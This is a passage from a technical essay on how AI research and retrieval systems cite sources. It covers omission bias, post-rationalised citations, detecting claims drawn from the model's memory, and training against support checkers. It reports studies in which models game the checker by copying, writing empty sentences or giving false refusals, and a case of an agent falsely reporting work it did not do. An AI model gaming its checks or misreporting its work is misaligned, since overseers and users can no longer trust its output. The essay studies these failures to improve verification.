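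| 4 | 400 | None | No |
| 5 | 500 | None | No |

The system writes, "In a study of 60 people over 65, the drug lowered blood pressure by 7 mmHg. A study of 90 people found a fall of 6 mmHg." A perfect checker passes both sentences, and the answer scores 100% on citation recall and precision. A reader would expect a fall of 6 or 7 mmHg, but the average across all 1,400 participants studied was about 0.7 mmHg.

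The check misses this because it compares each claim with the passages cited for it, and the misleading part is the choice of passages. The statistical guarantee from Goo and colleagues has the same limit, since it covers the catch rate and not whether the conclusion is correct.

Researchers who study news have long dealt with this problem. Under one definition in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), an article is biased if it omits facts a reasonable reader needs to interpret the main claim fairly, even if every statement is technically true. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in English and Chinese news into eight types. One type is missing comparative data, which is the omission in the five-study answer. Such omissions are hard to detect from the text alone. In *RCMN* (2026), models were much less reliable at identifying how a message misleads when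 that depended on omitted information.

Omission doesn't require any intent to deceive. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that what an agent finds early affects its later searches, the documents it opens and when it stops. They tested a public research agent on 36 debate questions, each with a fixed pool of documents. Every document had a score Y between −1 (against the claim) and 1 (for it), and the direction of a pool of N documents was the average:

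$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

If each favourable study in the invented example scored 1 and each of the others scored 0, the whole pool would average 0.4, but the two cited studies would average 1.

The team ran the agent with supporting documents ranked first and again with opposing documents ranked first. In 49% of the 216 runs, the first two documents the agent read differed from the whole pool in direction (for, against or neutral). This figure isn't a rate for ordinary searches, because the team deliberately tilted the rankings. Two documents can also easily misrepresent a pool by chance. The early difference still affected later searches. Paired runs began with the same query, but by the fourth round 63.9% of the pairs were using different queries.

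*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured one-sidedness in commercial systems as they stood on 27 August 2025. The study used 168 debate questions and counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side. On a larger set of questions, it also measured the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported.

| System | One-sided answers | Unsupported statements |
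|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 58.9% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 53.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% |

GPT-5 deep research had by far the best-supported statements, yet more than half of its answers to debate questions were one-sided. The test for balance is lenient, because an answer with 20 statements for one side and one for the other would pass.

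Some of the one-sidedness came from the questions. One asks why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and a system that answers it literally will list only reasons why it can't. When the team worded the same debate in opposite ways, GPT-5 gave one-sided answers in both directions. A user who already holds an opinion could therefore get a well-cited case for it. The figures for unsupported statements are rough, because the language model's judgments of support correlated with human judgments at only 0.62.

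Checking citations sentence by sentence may not improve the overall argument. Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, built a system that writes fact-checking articles and then uses an NLI model to repair the citations. It beat a baseline on citation recall (0.339 vs. 0.240) and precision (0.337 vs. 0.223), but its articles matched the content of professional ones less well than the baseline's did (0.245 vs. 0.298). The team concludes that the system cited good evidence without fully reproducing the reasoning that led to the verdict. Length may also have lowered the content score, because the system aimed for 250 to 450 words and the professional articles averaged 2,105.

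### What the remedies cost

A rule that answers may only restate their sources would eliminate synthesis claims. The user who asked about people over 65 would get the trial result and the report of dizziness, and would have to draw the conclusion themselves. The rule also wouldn't prevent omissions, since the five-study answer consists entirely of restatements. A model trained under such a rule may learn to write shorter, less informative answers.

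Strict enforcement can remove claims that the sources support. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back their clinical claims with verbatim quotations, and Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. When another model looked for the missing evidence in the sections Opus had read, the figure rose to 85.1%. The second model may have overstated the support, but deleting every claim without a sufficient quotation would probably have removed many supported ones.

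Marking inferences keeps them in the answer and warns the reader. *ScholarStack* (2026), a system for organising research papers, stores a conclusion drawn from several papers with its scope and basis, and labels each cited item as supporting, opposing or limiting. For the drug, the conclusion might be "It may also lower blood pressure in people over 65." The scope would be one trial of adults with a mean age of 48, and passage A would be labelled as supporting and passage B as limiting. These details add a few words and take some of the reader's attention. Marking a claim as an inference doesn't show whether the inference is sound, and unsupported facts could escape the check if the generator labelled them as inferences.

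A system can also write out the missing premise, as suggested for common knowledge. Here the premise is "The drug has about the same effect at every age." An entailment model can check that the conclusion follows from passage A and this premise, and the system can then look for a source for the premise. If it finds none, the reader at least knows what the conclusion depends on. But the entailment check is easier to pass with a strong premise, even a false one, because almost anything follows from a strong enough premise. Someone still has to judge whether the premise is true. For a choice between treatments, the premise may be a preference that no document can establish.

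Writing out premises also makes answers longer and slower to check. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that autonomous research systems are useful only if checking their work takes much less effort than producing it. Better links to the evidence can reduce that effort, and Guan's system made human checking 3.4 times faster per claim.

Of these remedies, only looking for contrary evidence directly targets omission. A simple way to measure omission is to calculate the share of retrieved documents that the answer cites, which Hasan and colleagues report as evidence coverage. The five-study answer would score 40% because it cites two of the five. But a system could raise its score to 100% by citing the other three studies only for their publication dates, so a person or program has to judge whether the answer conveys their findings.

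Xiao and colleagues propose a statistical correction for selective reading. A program first predicts every document's score, then adjusts the average prediction using the errors it made on the documents the agent read:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{m} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_t - m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

Here m̄ is the average predicted score for the whole pool, and Y and m are the actual and predicted scores of the document read in round t. p is the probability that the agent would choose that document, and s is the probability that the search would reach round t. T is the number of rounds completed, and K is the maximum allowed. A document that the agent was unlikely to choose gets more weight, because it stands in for similar ones that the agent probably missed. With few documents this estimate is erratic, so the final method keeps only part of the correction.

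In the test with the public agent, the method reduced the share of runs that got the direction wrong from 49% to 31%. Predicting the scores without reading any documents gave 33%, so most of the improvement came from the predictions. The method also needs a known pool of documents and a record of the selection probabilities, and a developer using ordinary web search has neither.

If the agent cannot find some of the documents, the method gives a range for the true average. When a share ρ of the documents is unreachable and the reachable ones average θ₊, the true average lies between (1 − ρ)θ₊ − ρ and (1 − ρ)θ₊ + ρ. If studies 3 to 5 were unreachable, the range would run from −0.2 to 1.0, which is too wide to settle the question.

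A complete pool of evidence still has to be weighted. In the example, 40% of the evidence is favourable if each study counts equally, but 11% is if each participant counts equally. Searching for more evidence also takes time, and Onweller and colleagues found that support for individual claims fell as agents searched more.

Abstaining is the safest response when the passages lack the fact the user wants. *RefusalBench* (2025) pairs a question about a court's ruling with a passage that says only that the jury deliberated for two days, so the system should decline to answer. But abstaining leaves the user without an answer, and setting the threshold means judging how much evidence is enough. A refusal can also hide useful partial evidence, such as the trial in younger adults.

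A better response to the blood-pressure question would combine several of these remedies: "In a trial of 412 adults with a mean age of 48, the drug lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg. The passages give no blood-pressure result for people over 65, who reported dizziness more often than younger patients. The drug may also lower blood pressure at that age, but this is an inference from the trial." A checker with both passages could test the first two sentences. A doctor would still need to judge whether the inference is reasonable.

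## Whether the cited passage is where the claim came from

A reader who sees a citation usually assumes that the passage supports the claim and that the system got the claim from that passage. A support check tests only the first assumption. If a model had learned about the blood-pressure trial during training, it could write "the drug lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg" from memory and then cite passage A because the figure matches. The sentence would pass the check even though the model didn't get the figure from passage A.

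A claim's provenance is where it came from, which in these systems is either a retrieved passage or the model's memory (what its weights hold from training). *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) similarly distinguishes corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which looks for the training data that led the model to produce it. Researchers now also use "contributive" for attribution to passages in the prompt.

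### Citations added to remembered answers

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the passage, the passage supports the statement, and the passage causally influenced the statement. A citation is post-rationalised if the model answers from memory and then finds a passage that seems to fit.

In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 mentions only Berlin's nightlife. A model that remembers the answer might cite either one. If it cites document 2, a checker can catch the error because that document doesn't support the answer. But if it cites document 1, the citation is correct and the output is identical to that of a model that read the answer there.

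Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised, but this isn't a rate for ordinary answers. It comes from a test of Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries with answers in Wikipedia. The test had three steps:

1. The model answered each question from five passages and cited them.
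2. The team took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited for it.
3. The model answered again, and the team recorded whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

The model did so 57% of the time when the altered passage was one it had judged relevant but hadn't cited, 55% when it had cited the passage for something else, and 12% when the passage was a random document.

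Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. For relevant but uncited passages, the rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions and ranged from 2.9% to 14.8% across four question sets. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. In one case, Qwen correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

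These tests show that a model can cite a passage because it contains matching words, but they don't show that the answer came from memory. Qwen may have read the Ledger article both times and cited the wrong passage the second time. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the planted words really are in the altered passage, so a model that cites it could be trying to follow its instructions. A good checker should still catch the cartoon citation, because four words of an unfinished sentence don't establish who played the Joker.

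Some evidence from inside a model suggests that citing and answering are partly separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on each question with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation. Much of the effect came from matching names, such as "Uganda" appearing in both the question and the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself ("Kampala") mattered less than they had expected. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. However, they did this analysis on one small model, with one document at a time, and didn't trace how the model produces its answers.

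### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models answer from memory. They gave six open models 800 questions from ASQA, with five retrieved passages for each. When a model's answer contained a number, such as a date, that also appeared in the passages, a program replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that then gave the false number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had used its memory.

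For instance, when the program changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in the passages, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of them. When the program changed the year of the first iPhone's release to 1967, the same model answered "June 29, 1967", which is false but does come from the passages it cited.

| Model | Claims that kept the remembered value | Share of these with a citation | Share of passage-based claims with a citation |
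|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the remembered claims still had a citation. A reader therefore couldn't have told which claims came from the passages by checking whether they had a citation.

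The exact rates depend on how the test is designed. An early version changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original number in a title. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. In another 140 cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value but also gave the one from its memory and flagged the source as apparently wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these cases as passage-based, and leaving them out would raise that model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

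The rate was also higher when the change was larger. When the false date was two to five years from the true one, the rate was 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. When it was 120 to 200 years away, the rates were 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgment, so Abbas and colleagues suggest that the test is better described as measuring resistance to contradicting evidence.

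The rates from tests with edited passages don't show how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised. Ordinary passages usually agree with the model's memory, and a model that changes its answer to match an edited passage might have relied on memory if nobody had edited the passage. When both would lead to the same answer, both may have contributed.

### Looking for signs of memory

Generating every answer again with edited passages is slow, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a faster way to detect claims that came from the model's memory. They compared methods by AUROC (called AUC earlier), which here measures how well a method separates those claims from ones based on the passage. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

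| What the method measures | Mean AUROC over the six models |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's probabilities at the disputed number when the passages are removed | 0.79 |
| The same change over a whole sentence or answer | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Effect of particular passages on the claim's probability | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 0.51 |

The best method uses the model's uncertainty at the point where it writes the number. If the model gives probability p to each possible next token, its uncertainty is the entropy

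$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The score is the entropy without the passages minus the entropy with them. Suppose a model gives one year a probability of 95% and another 5% when it has the passages, for an entropy of 0.29 bits. If it gave those years 90% and 10% without the passages (0.47 bits), the passages reduced its uncertainty by only 0.18 bits, which suggests that it remembered the date. If it had found ten years equally likely without them (3.32 bits), the reduction would be 3.03 bits.

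Many methods instead trace an output to parts of the input by deleting passages and measuring how much less likely the output becomes. One of these, ContextCite, deletes random combinations of passages and fits a simple statistical model to the effects. It scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B. Deleting a passage doesn't delete what the model remembers, so a passage can support the answer and still seem unimportant. Other tracing methods use attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of its input. *Tokengeist* (2026) reports that they need one run of the model where ContextCite needs 64, and that they locate the relevant text more accurately in conversations with AI agents. That comparison doesn't test whether they can detect when an answer came from the model's memory.

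Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found the same weakness with a different design. They trained models on one set of cybersecurity documents, then supplied passages from that set mixed with passages from other documents. They tested whether four tracing methods could tell the two kinds apart, and the best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the passages were labelled only by whether the model had trained on them, and it could still have used a supplied passage it had trained on when answering.

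Even a mean AUROC of 0.79 isn't good enough for most uses. It assumes that the system knows which number to test. When the program had to search every number in the answer, the score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. At best, 45% of flagged claims came from memory. Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs of the two errors. If missing a remembered claim is c times as bad as wrongly flagging a passage-based one, flagging helps only when

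$$\text{share of flags that are right} > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

If a miss and a false flag are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half the flags are right, and no model reached that. If a miss is three times as bad, more than a quarter must be right. Flagging would then have reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by at most about 7% for any other model.

The method detects whether the model could have produced a claim without the passages, not whether it did, and a better threshold wouldn't fix that. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of them.

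### Why the entailment check failed

Abbas and colleagues argue that a support check can't detect claims a model makes from memory, because the model chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. Their experiment doesn't show this, because the program had removed the remembered number from every passage, so the passages contradicted the remembered claims. A sound checker would flag the claim that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037, because the cited passages give 1866, and it would pass the claim about a 1967 iPhone, which its cited passage supports.

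Abbas and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-7B show that the task should have been easy. The cited passage contained the claimed number for none of the 35 remembered claims and for 96.5% of the passage-based ones. A simple text search for the number would therefore have had an AUROC of (1 + 0.965) / 2, or about 0.98. The entailment model scored 0.53 when it read the cited passage, and on average it gave the remembered claims more support (0.33) than the passage-based ones (0.21). Abbas and colleagues report that the model missed a contradiction in the text it was reading, but they attribute the failure to the nature of support checks.

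The chance-level result is therefore evidence of a weak checker. Three other entailment models did about as badly, but all four were small and similar, and Abbas and colleagues didn't test a large language model as a checker. A remembered claim and an edited passage can share nearly every word except the number, and earlier entailment models had trouble with such pairs. The system in *UKP-Athene* (2018) failed to reject a claim that the heart beats about 22 times a minute when the evidence gave 72. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), misleading word overlap accounted for 29% of a leading model's errors. Mismatched numbers are also common outside experiments. *EQUATE* (2019) cites a collection of real contradictions from Wikipedia and Google News, 29% of which came from numbers.

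If nobody has edited the cited passage, even a better checker couldn't tell whether the model took a claim from it, because that depends on what happened inside the model. Suppose the passage and the answer both give the date 1037. The checker receives the same two texts whether the model read the date or remembered it, so it must reach the same verdict on whether the passage supports the answer.

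Researchers could measure this limit by using the edited passages only to label each claim as remembered or passage-based, then running a reliable checker on the original answers and passages. The checker might separate the two groups somewhat better than chance if remembered claims tend to have worse citations. It still couldn't distinguish two correct citations that differ only in where the claim came from.

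### Whether provenance matters to the reader

A reader who only wants supported claims can reasonably ignore where the model got them. If the cited passage gives 1037 as the founding date, the reader can confirm the date however the model arrived at it. Historians often remember a date and then look up a source for it, and few people would consider the footnote dishonest. Some AI systems are designed to work this way, writing the answer first and searching for citations afterwards.

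Abbas and colleagues object that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce. That seems wrong in general. If a model remembers a date from one source and then finds it in an unrelated one, two sources agree, which is better evidence than a date copied from a single passage. The objection is stronger when the memory and the passage both come from the same Wikipedia article, or when the model cites the one passage that matches its memory and leaves out four that don't. But learning that the model remembered the date doesn't help a reader find the omitted passages.

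Provenance matters much more when the claim is about how the system did its work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro that reported coding two historical texts "in full", although the downloaded text broke off partway. The agent also reported a cross-check based on catalogues of 30 and 14 items, but its code contained no such catalogues, only two shorter lists of scores that the agent had assigned itself. A language model grading the report gave it full marks. No passage from the historical texts could have supported or refuted these statements, so a checker would have needed the agent's logs. The same applies to a phrase like "according to the documents you uploaded" if it means that the system consulted them.

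Provenance can also help when the checker wrongly passes an unsupported claim, because the claim may still be true. A claim from the model's memory is likely to be true if the training data covered the subject well, and much less likely if they barely mentioned it. In the test by Abbas and colleagues, memory usually gave the right number and the edited passages a false one, so a warning that a claim came from memory doesn't mean the claim is false. Still, provenance seems to help in finding hallucinations. *TPA* (2025) describes a detector that traces the probability of each token to sources such as the retrieved text and the model's stored knowledge. Removing either source consistently made the detector less accurate.

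The strongest practical reason to care where a claim came from is that documents change. Suppose a hospital lowers the maximum dose in its guideline from 20 mg to 10 mg. A model that learned the old dose might keep writing 20 mg and cite the new guideline. A sound checker would catch this, but the entailment models in the test by Abbas and colleagues might not. If the hospital withdraws the guideline, even a sound checker may not help, because the model can cite any other document that still gives 20 mg. The hospital also couldn't rely on citation records to tell which answers depended on the guideline. It could test in advance whether answers depend on its documents by changing doses in a copy of them and asking the same questions again, which requires one extra answer per question.

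## What happens when a model is trained to pass the check

The argument for checked citations assumes that the check doesn't depend on the generator's goals. This is most plausible when a developer runs the checker on finished answers and doesn't use the results to train the generator. But developers also use checkers in training. For example, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes VERITAS, a method that adds measures of faithfulness to the reward for models that search before they answer. The reward is a score for each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

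Training a model to pass the check can lead to reward hacking, in which the model scores well on the check while doing worse at what the check is meant to measure.

### Filtering, resampling and training

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, illustrates the difference between selecting with a test and training on it. It describes asking people in the street to translate a French phrase. The first person who can do it probably speaks French. But if a poster offers £1,000,000 to the first person who can say a certain sentence in French, someone who doesn't speak French can have ChatGPT translate it and collect the money. The winner is then no more likely to speak French than anyone else in the street.

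Filtering a fixed generator's answers is like the first case, and training the generator on the checker's verdicts is like the second. Suppose a checker misses 5% of obvious citation errors and 80% of subtle ones. The numbers in the table are invented and show unsupported claims per 100 written.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors written | 8 | 1 |
| Subtle errors written | 2 | 5 |
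| Obvious errors that pass | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Subtle errors that pass | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| All errors that pass | 2.0 | 4.05 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 33% |

The generator now writes fewer unsupported claims, but twice as many reach the reader as before. The checker hasn't changed, but its catch rate fell because the generator writes more of the errors that the checker tends to miss.

Resampling falls between filtering and training. The system generates new answers until one passes, or generates many and keeps the highest-scoring one, as WebGPT did. The generator's weights stay the same, so it doesn't learn from the checker, but each attempt gives an unsupported claim another chance to pass. Suppose the passages don't contain the answer and the checker wrongly passes 5% of unsupported claims. A filter would let one through 5% of the time. A system that tried up to 20 times would let one through 64%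 of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

An answer that passes only after many attempts therefore deserves less trust. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which studies mathematical problems, gives the probability that a passed answer is wrong as

$$\Psi = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\rho_{\text{pass}}}$$

Here α is the share of attempts that are correct, ε is the share of wrong attempts that the checker passes, and ρ_pass is the share of all attempts that pass. Suppose the checker passes every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If half of all attempts pass, about 2% of the passed answers are wrong, but if only one attempt in 20 passes, 39% of them are wrong. Human experts who re-examined passed solutions also found more false passes on problems that had needed more attempts.

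*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in programming, with human-written tests as the checker. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes were more common on the harder tasks that remained. The harm from those false passes could soon outweigh the benefit of trying again.

### Why copying raises the reward

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained open models directly on a support check. Their checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, estimates the probability that the retrieved passages support a sentence, and accepts the sentence if that probability is at least 0.5. The reward for an answer is the share of its sentences that the checker accepts.

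The team counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words were in verbatim runs of five or more words from the passages, and as self-written otherwise. Let ρ be the copied share of an answer's sentences, and let s_c and s_a be the fractions of copied and self-written sentences that the checker accepts. Copied sentences then add ρs_c to the reward, and self-written ones add (1 − ρ)s_a. Collecting the terms in ρ gives

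$$R = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a)$$

Copying more sentences raises the reward whenever s_c is greater than s_a, which is usually the case because a passage supports sentences copied from it. When Qwen3.5-9B answered the general-knowledge questions in ASQA before training, the checker rejected 4.2% of its copied sentences and 15.3% of its self-written ones. At those rates, increasing the share of copied sentences from 30% to 80% raises an answer's expected reward from 0.880 to 0.936, even though the model is no better at writing supported sentences of its own.

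The checker accepts copied sentences more often, which is largely justified. In a separate dataset with human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences contained errors, compared with 12.2% of self-written ones. Selection alone also increased copying for every model and question set when the team sampled eight answers per question from untrained models and kept the one with the highest reward.

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B with a standard method called GRPO. The model writes eight answers to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The table gives the results on ASQA, all as percentages except the number of words.

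| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

An empty sentence is one the checker would accept with only the question as evidence, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The column gives the share of accepted self-written sentences that are empty. Exact match is the share of the correct short answers that appear in the response.

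Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum while making the answers much worse. By the end of training, 81.0% of answers had no self-written sentence. Llama-3.1-8B, trained the same way, learned a different shortcut. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward reached 99.8%, but its responses contained only 0.5% of the correct short answers.

Pham and colleagues accept that a plain support reward suits applications that prefer verbatim quotation. But the fall in exact match shows that many of the quotations didn't answer the question.

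### Why the penalties didn't solve it

The KL penalty lowers the score of a model whose output probabilities move away from those of the original model. It kept copying at about its old level, but refusals more than doubled and more of the sentences were empty. In theory, the best model under this penalty gives an answer y the probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

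where π_ref(y) is the original model's probability for the answer and β is the strength of the penalty. An answer gets the same increase whether its high reward comes from careful writing or from a shortcut. At the team's setting of β = 0.04, a reward 0.1 higher makes an answer e²·⁵, or about 12, times as likely relative to another. A stronger penalty would shrink the shortcut, but it would also shrink any real improvement.

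The copying penalty, which subtracts points for copied words, reduced copying to 11.8%, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of questions. Refusals incur no penalty because they contain no copied words, and the checker must have accepted most of them, since the reward could not otherwise have reached 92.0.

Many refusals were also wrong. Across all question sets, the models with this penalty refused 3,821 times, and a language model judged that the passages at least partly answered the question in 47.2% of those cases. The sentence "The provided passages do not contain the answer" is a false claim about the passages if they do contain it.

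These refusals are stronger evidence against the premise than the copying is, because the checker is wrong to accept a false refusal but usually right to accept a copied sentence, even when it is useless as an answer. Training made the model write many more false refusals. The checker may accept them because it splits long passages into pieces and takes the highest score, so a single piece without the answer might be enough for a refusal to pass.

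### Credit for each sentence

Pham and colleagues' own remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), gives credit to sentences instead of whole answers. A sentence must pass three tests:

- Copying: fewer than half of its words come from verbatim runs in the passages.
- Emptiness: the checker doesn't accept it with only the question as evidence.
- Support: the checker accepts it with the passages as evidence.

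A sentence that fails any test gets no credit. If it passes all three and the checker gives it a probability p of being supported, its credit is

$$\phi(p) = 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The credit is 0 at p = 0.5, about 0.58 at p = 0.75 and 1 at p = 1, so training favours sentences that the checker scores with high confidence. ASC compares each sentence's credit with the average across the sentences in the eight answers. A copied, empty or unsupported sentence therefore always ranks last, even in a good answer.

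Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same credit, based on the reward for the whole answer. In one example, an answer with one copied, one empty and one supported sentence had a high reward, so GRPO made all three more likely. ASC made only the supported sentence more likely. More generally, among the sentences whose probability GRPO changed, it raised the probability of copied sentences almost as often (72.0%) as that of supported, self-written sentences that weren't empty (75.5%).

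The team tested ASC with four models on five question sets, three of which were not used in training. Gemma-4-31B, which is from a different model family than the training checker, checked self-written sentences for errors. Another checker not used in training counted the supported ones. The table gives averages over the five sets.

| Model | Errors before | Errors after | Supported self-written sentences per answer, before | After |
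|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% | 2.9% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% | 5.4% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 10.9% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 16.1% | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC lowered the error rate by a median of 38% and increased supported self-written sentences by a median of 46%. The other training methods lowered errors by 31% to 36%, so ASC's main advantage was that its models made fewer errors without writing less or refusing to answer more often. Exact match scores on ASQA stayed within one point of the original models' scores.

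Removing either of the added tests made the results worse. Without the copying test, the share of copied words for Qwen3.5-9B rose from 22.2% to 33.3%. Without the test for emptiness, the error rate on one of the unseen question sets rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

A model could still pass the copying test by paraphrasing closely, since the test compares only words. The trained models didn't seem to do this. They wrote fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations.

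ASC also made models refuse less often, including when they should have refused. The team looked at questions that the original model had rightly declined and the trained model answered. In 181 comparisons, the judge gave the trained model's answers a win rate of only 32.3%, counting ties as half a win. This is a drawback in a system meant to reduce hallucination. The error rate in these answers was only 5.5%, so most of the sentences were probably supported but didn't answer the question.

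### Whether ordinary training has a similar effect

Pham and colleagues changed the reward themselves, so they could see what the change caused. Naboulsi studied models that other developers had already trained, without retrieval or a support check.

In models with further training after pretraining, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 34.2% to 73.7% when the prompt asked for sources. In models without it, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mainly because they largely stopped citing. Longer answers don't explain the rise. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources produced a rate 28.4 percentage points lower than asking for citations, or 12.6 points lower in the analysis exactly as Naboulsi preregistered it.

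Naboulsi had also predicted that further training would increase the rate of invented citations most steeply for questions about real but obscure sources, rather than well-known or nonexistent ones, on the theory that training teaches models to invent a citation when they can't recall one. The rate for obscure sources did rise, from 4.8% to 56.7%, but the rate for well-known sources rose about as steeply. Adding three more models didn't change this result.

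Reward hacking is also a less likely explanation because most of the increase had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers and receives no reward.

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven. Models that have learned to follow instructions may supply citations when asked, whether or not they know any real ones. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training. Qwen2.5-72B, a model without further training, also invented more when asked for sources (from 47.8% to 71.7%), which neither explanation predicts. The rates are rough, because the detection system found only 78% of the invented citations in a hand-checked sample and one person made all the human labels.

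The study does show that an unchecked reward could favour invented citations. The simple scoring model described earlier rated the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, but only 52% of the time when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward that checks whether the cited sources support the answer would remove this incentive, but not the shortcuts that Pham and colleagues found.

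### When the checker shares the generator's mistakes

Even if the generator hasn't been trained to pass the check, its errors can be the ones the checker is most likely to miss. For example, if both models tend to overlook the word "may" in a source, the generator will drop it from a claim and the checker will pass the result.

Using the same model to write answers and check them is risky. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites several studies of self-preference, the tendency of a language model to favour its own outputs when it acts as a judge. A model might also prefer its own answers because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used the verdicts of other models as a reference. It found that writing style and the judge's further training affect the bias.

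These studies mostly concern which answer is better, so they are only indirect evidence about support checks. Qian and colleagues found lower citation quality when Llama 3 8B checked its own statements than when a separate NLI model checked them, but Llama may simply have been a worse checker.

Using a different model helps less if the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this overlap for models that choose the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the average correlation between the errors of leading models from different providers was 0.42, about the same as between Gemini models (0.40). It was 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one.

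If two checkers each miss a share m of unsupported claims and their errors have correlation r, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

If each checker misses 20% of unsupported claims, 5.1% of these claims get past both when the correlation between the checkers' misses is 0.07, and 10.7% do when it is 0.42. A somewhat less accurate open-weight checker could therefore be a better second check than another leading model.

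Using a different type of checker doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models that grade text against written criteria. The language models also made nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. Shared training data could explain this, but so could unwritten conventions that the human graders followed.

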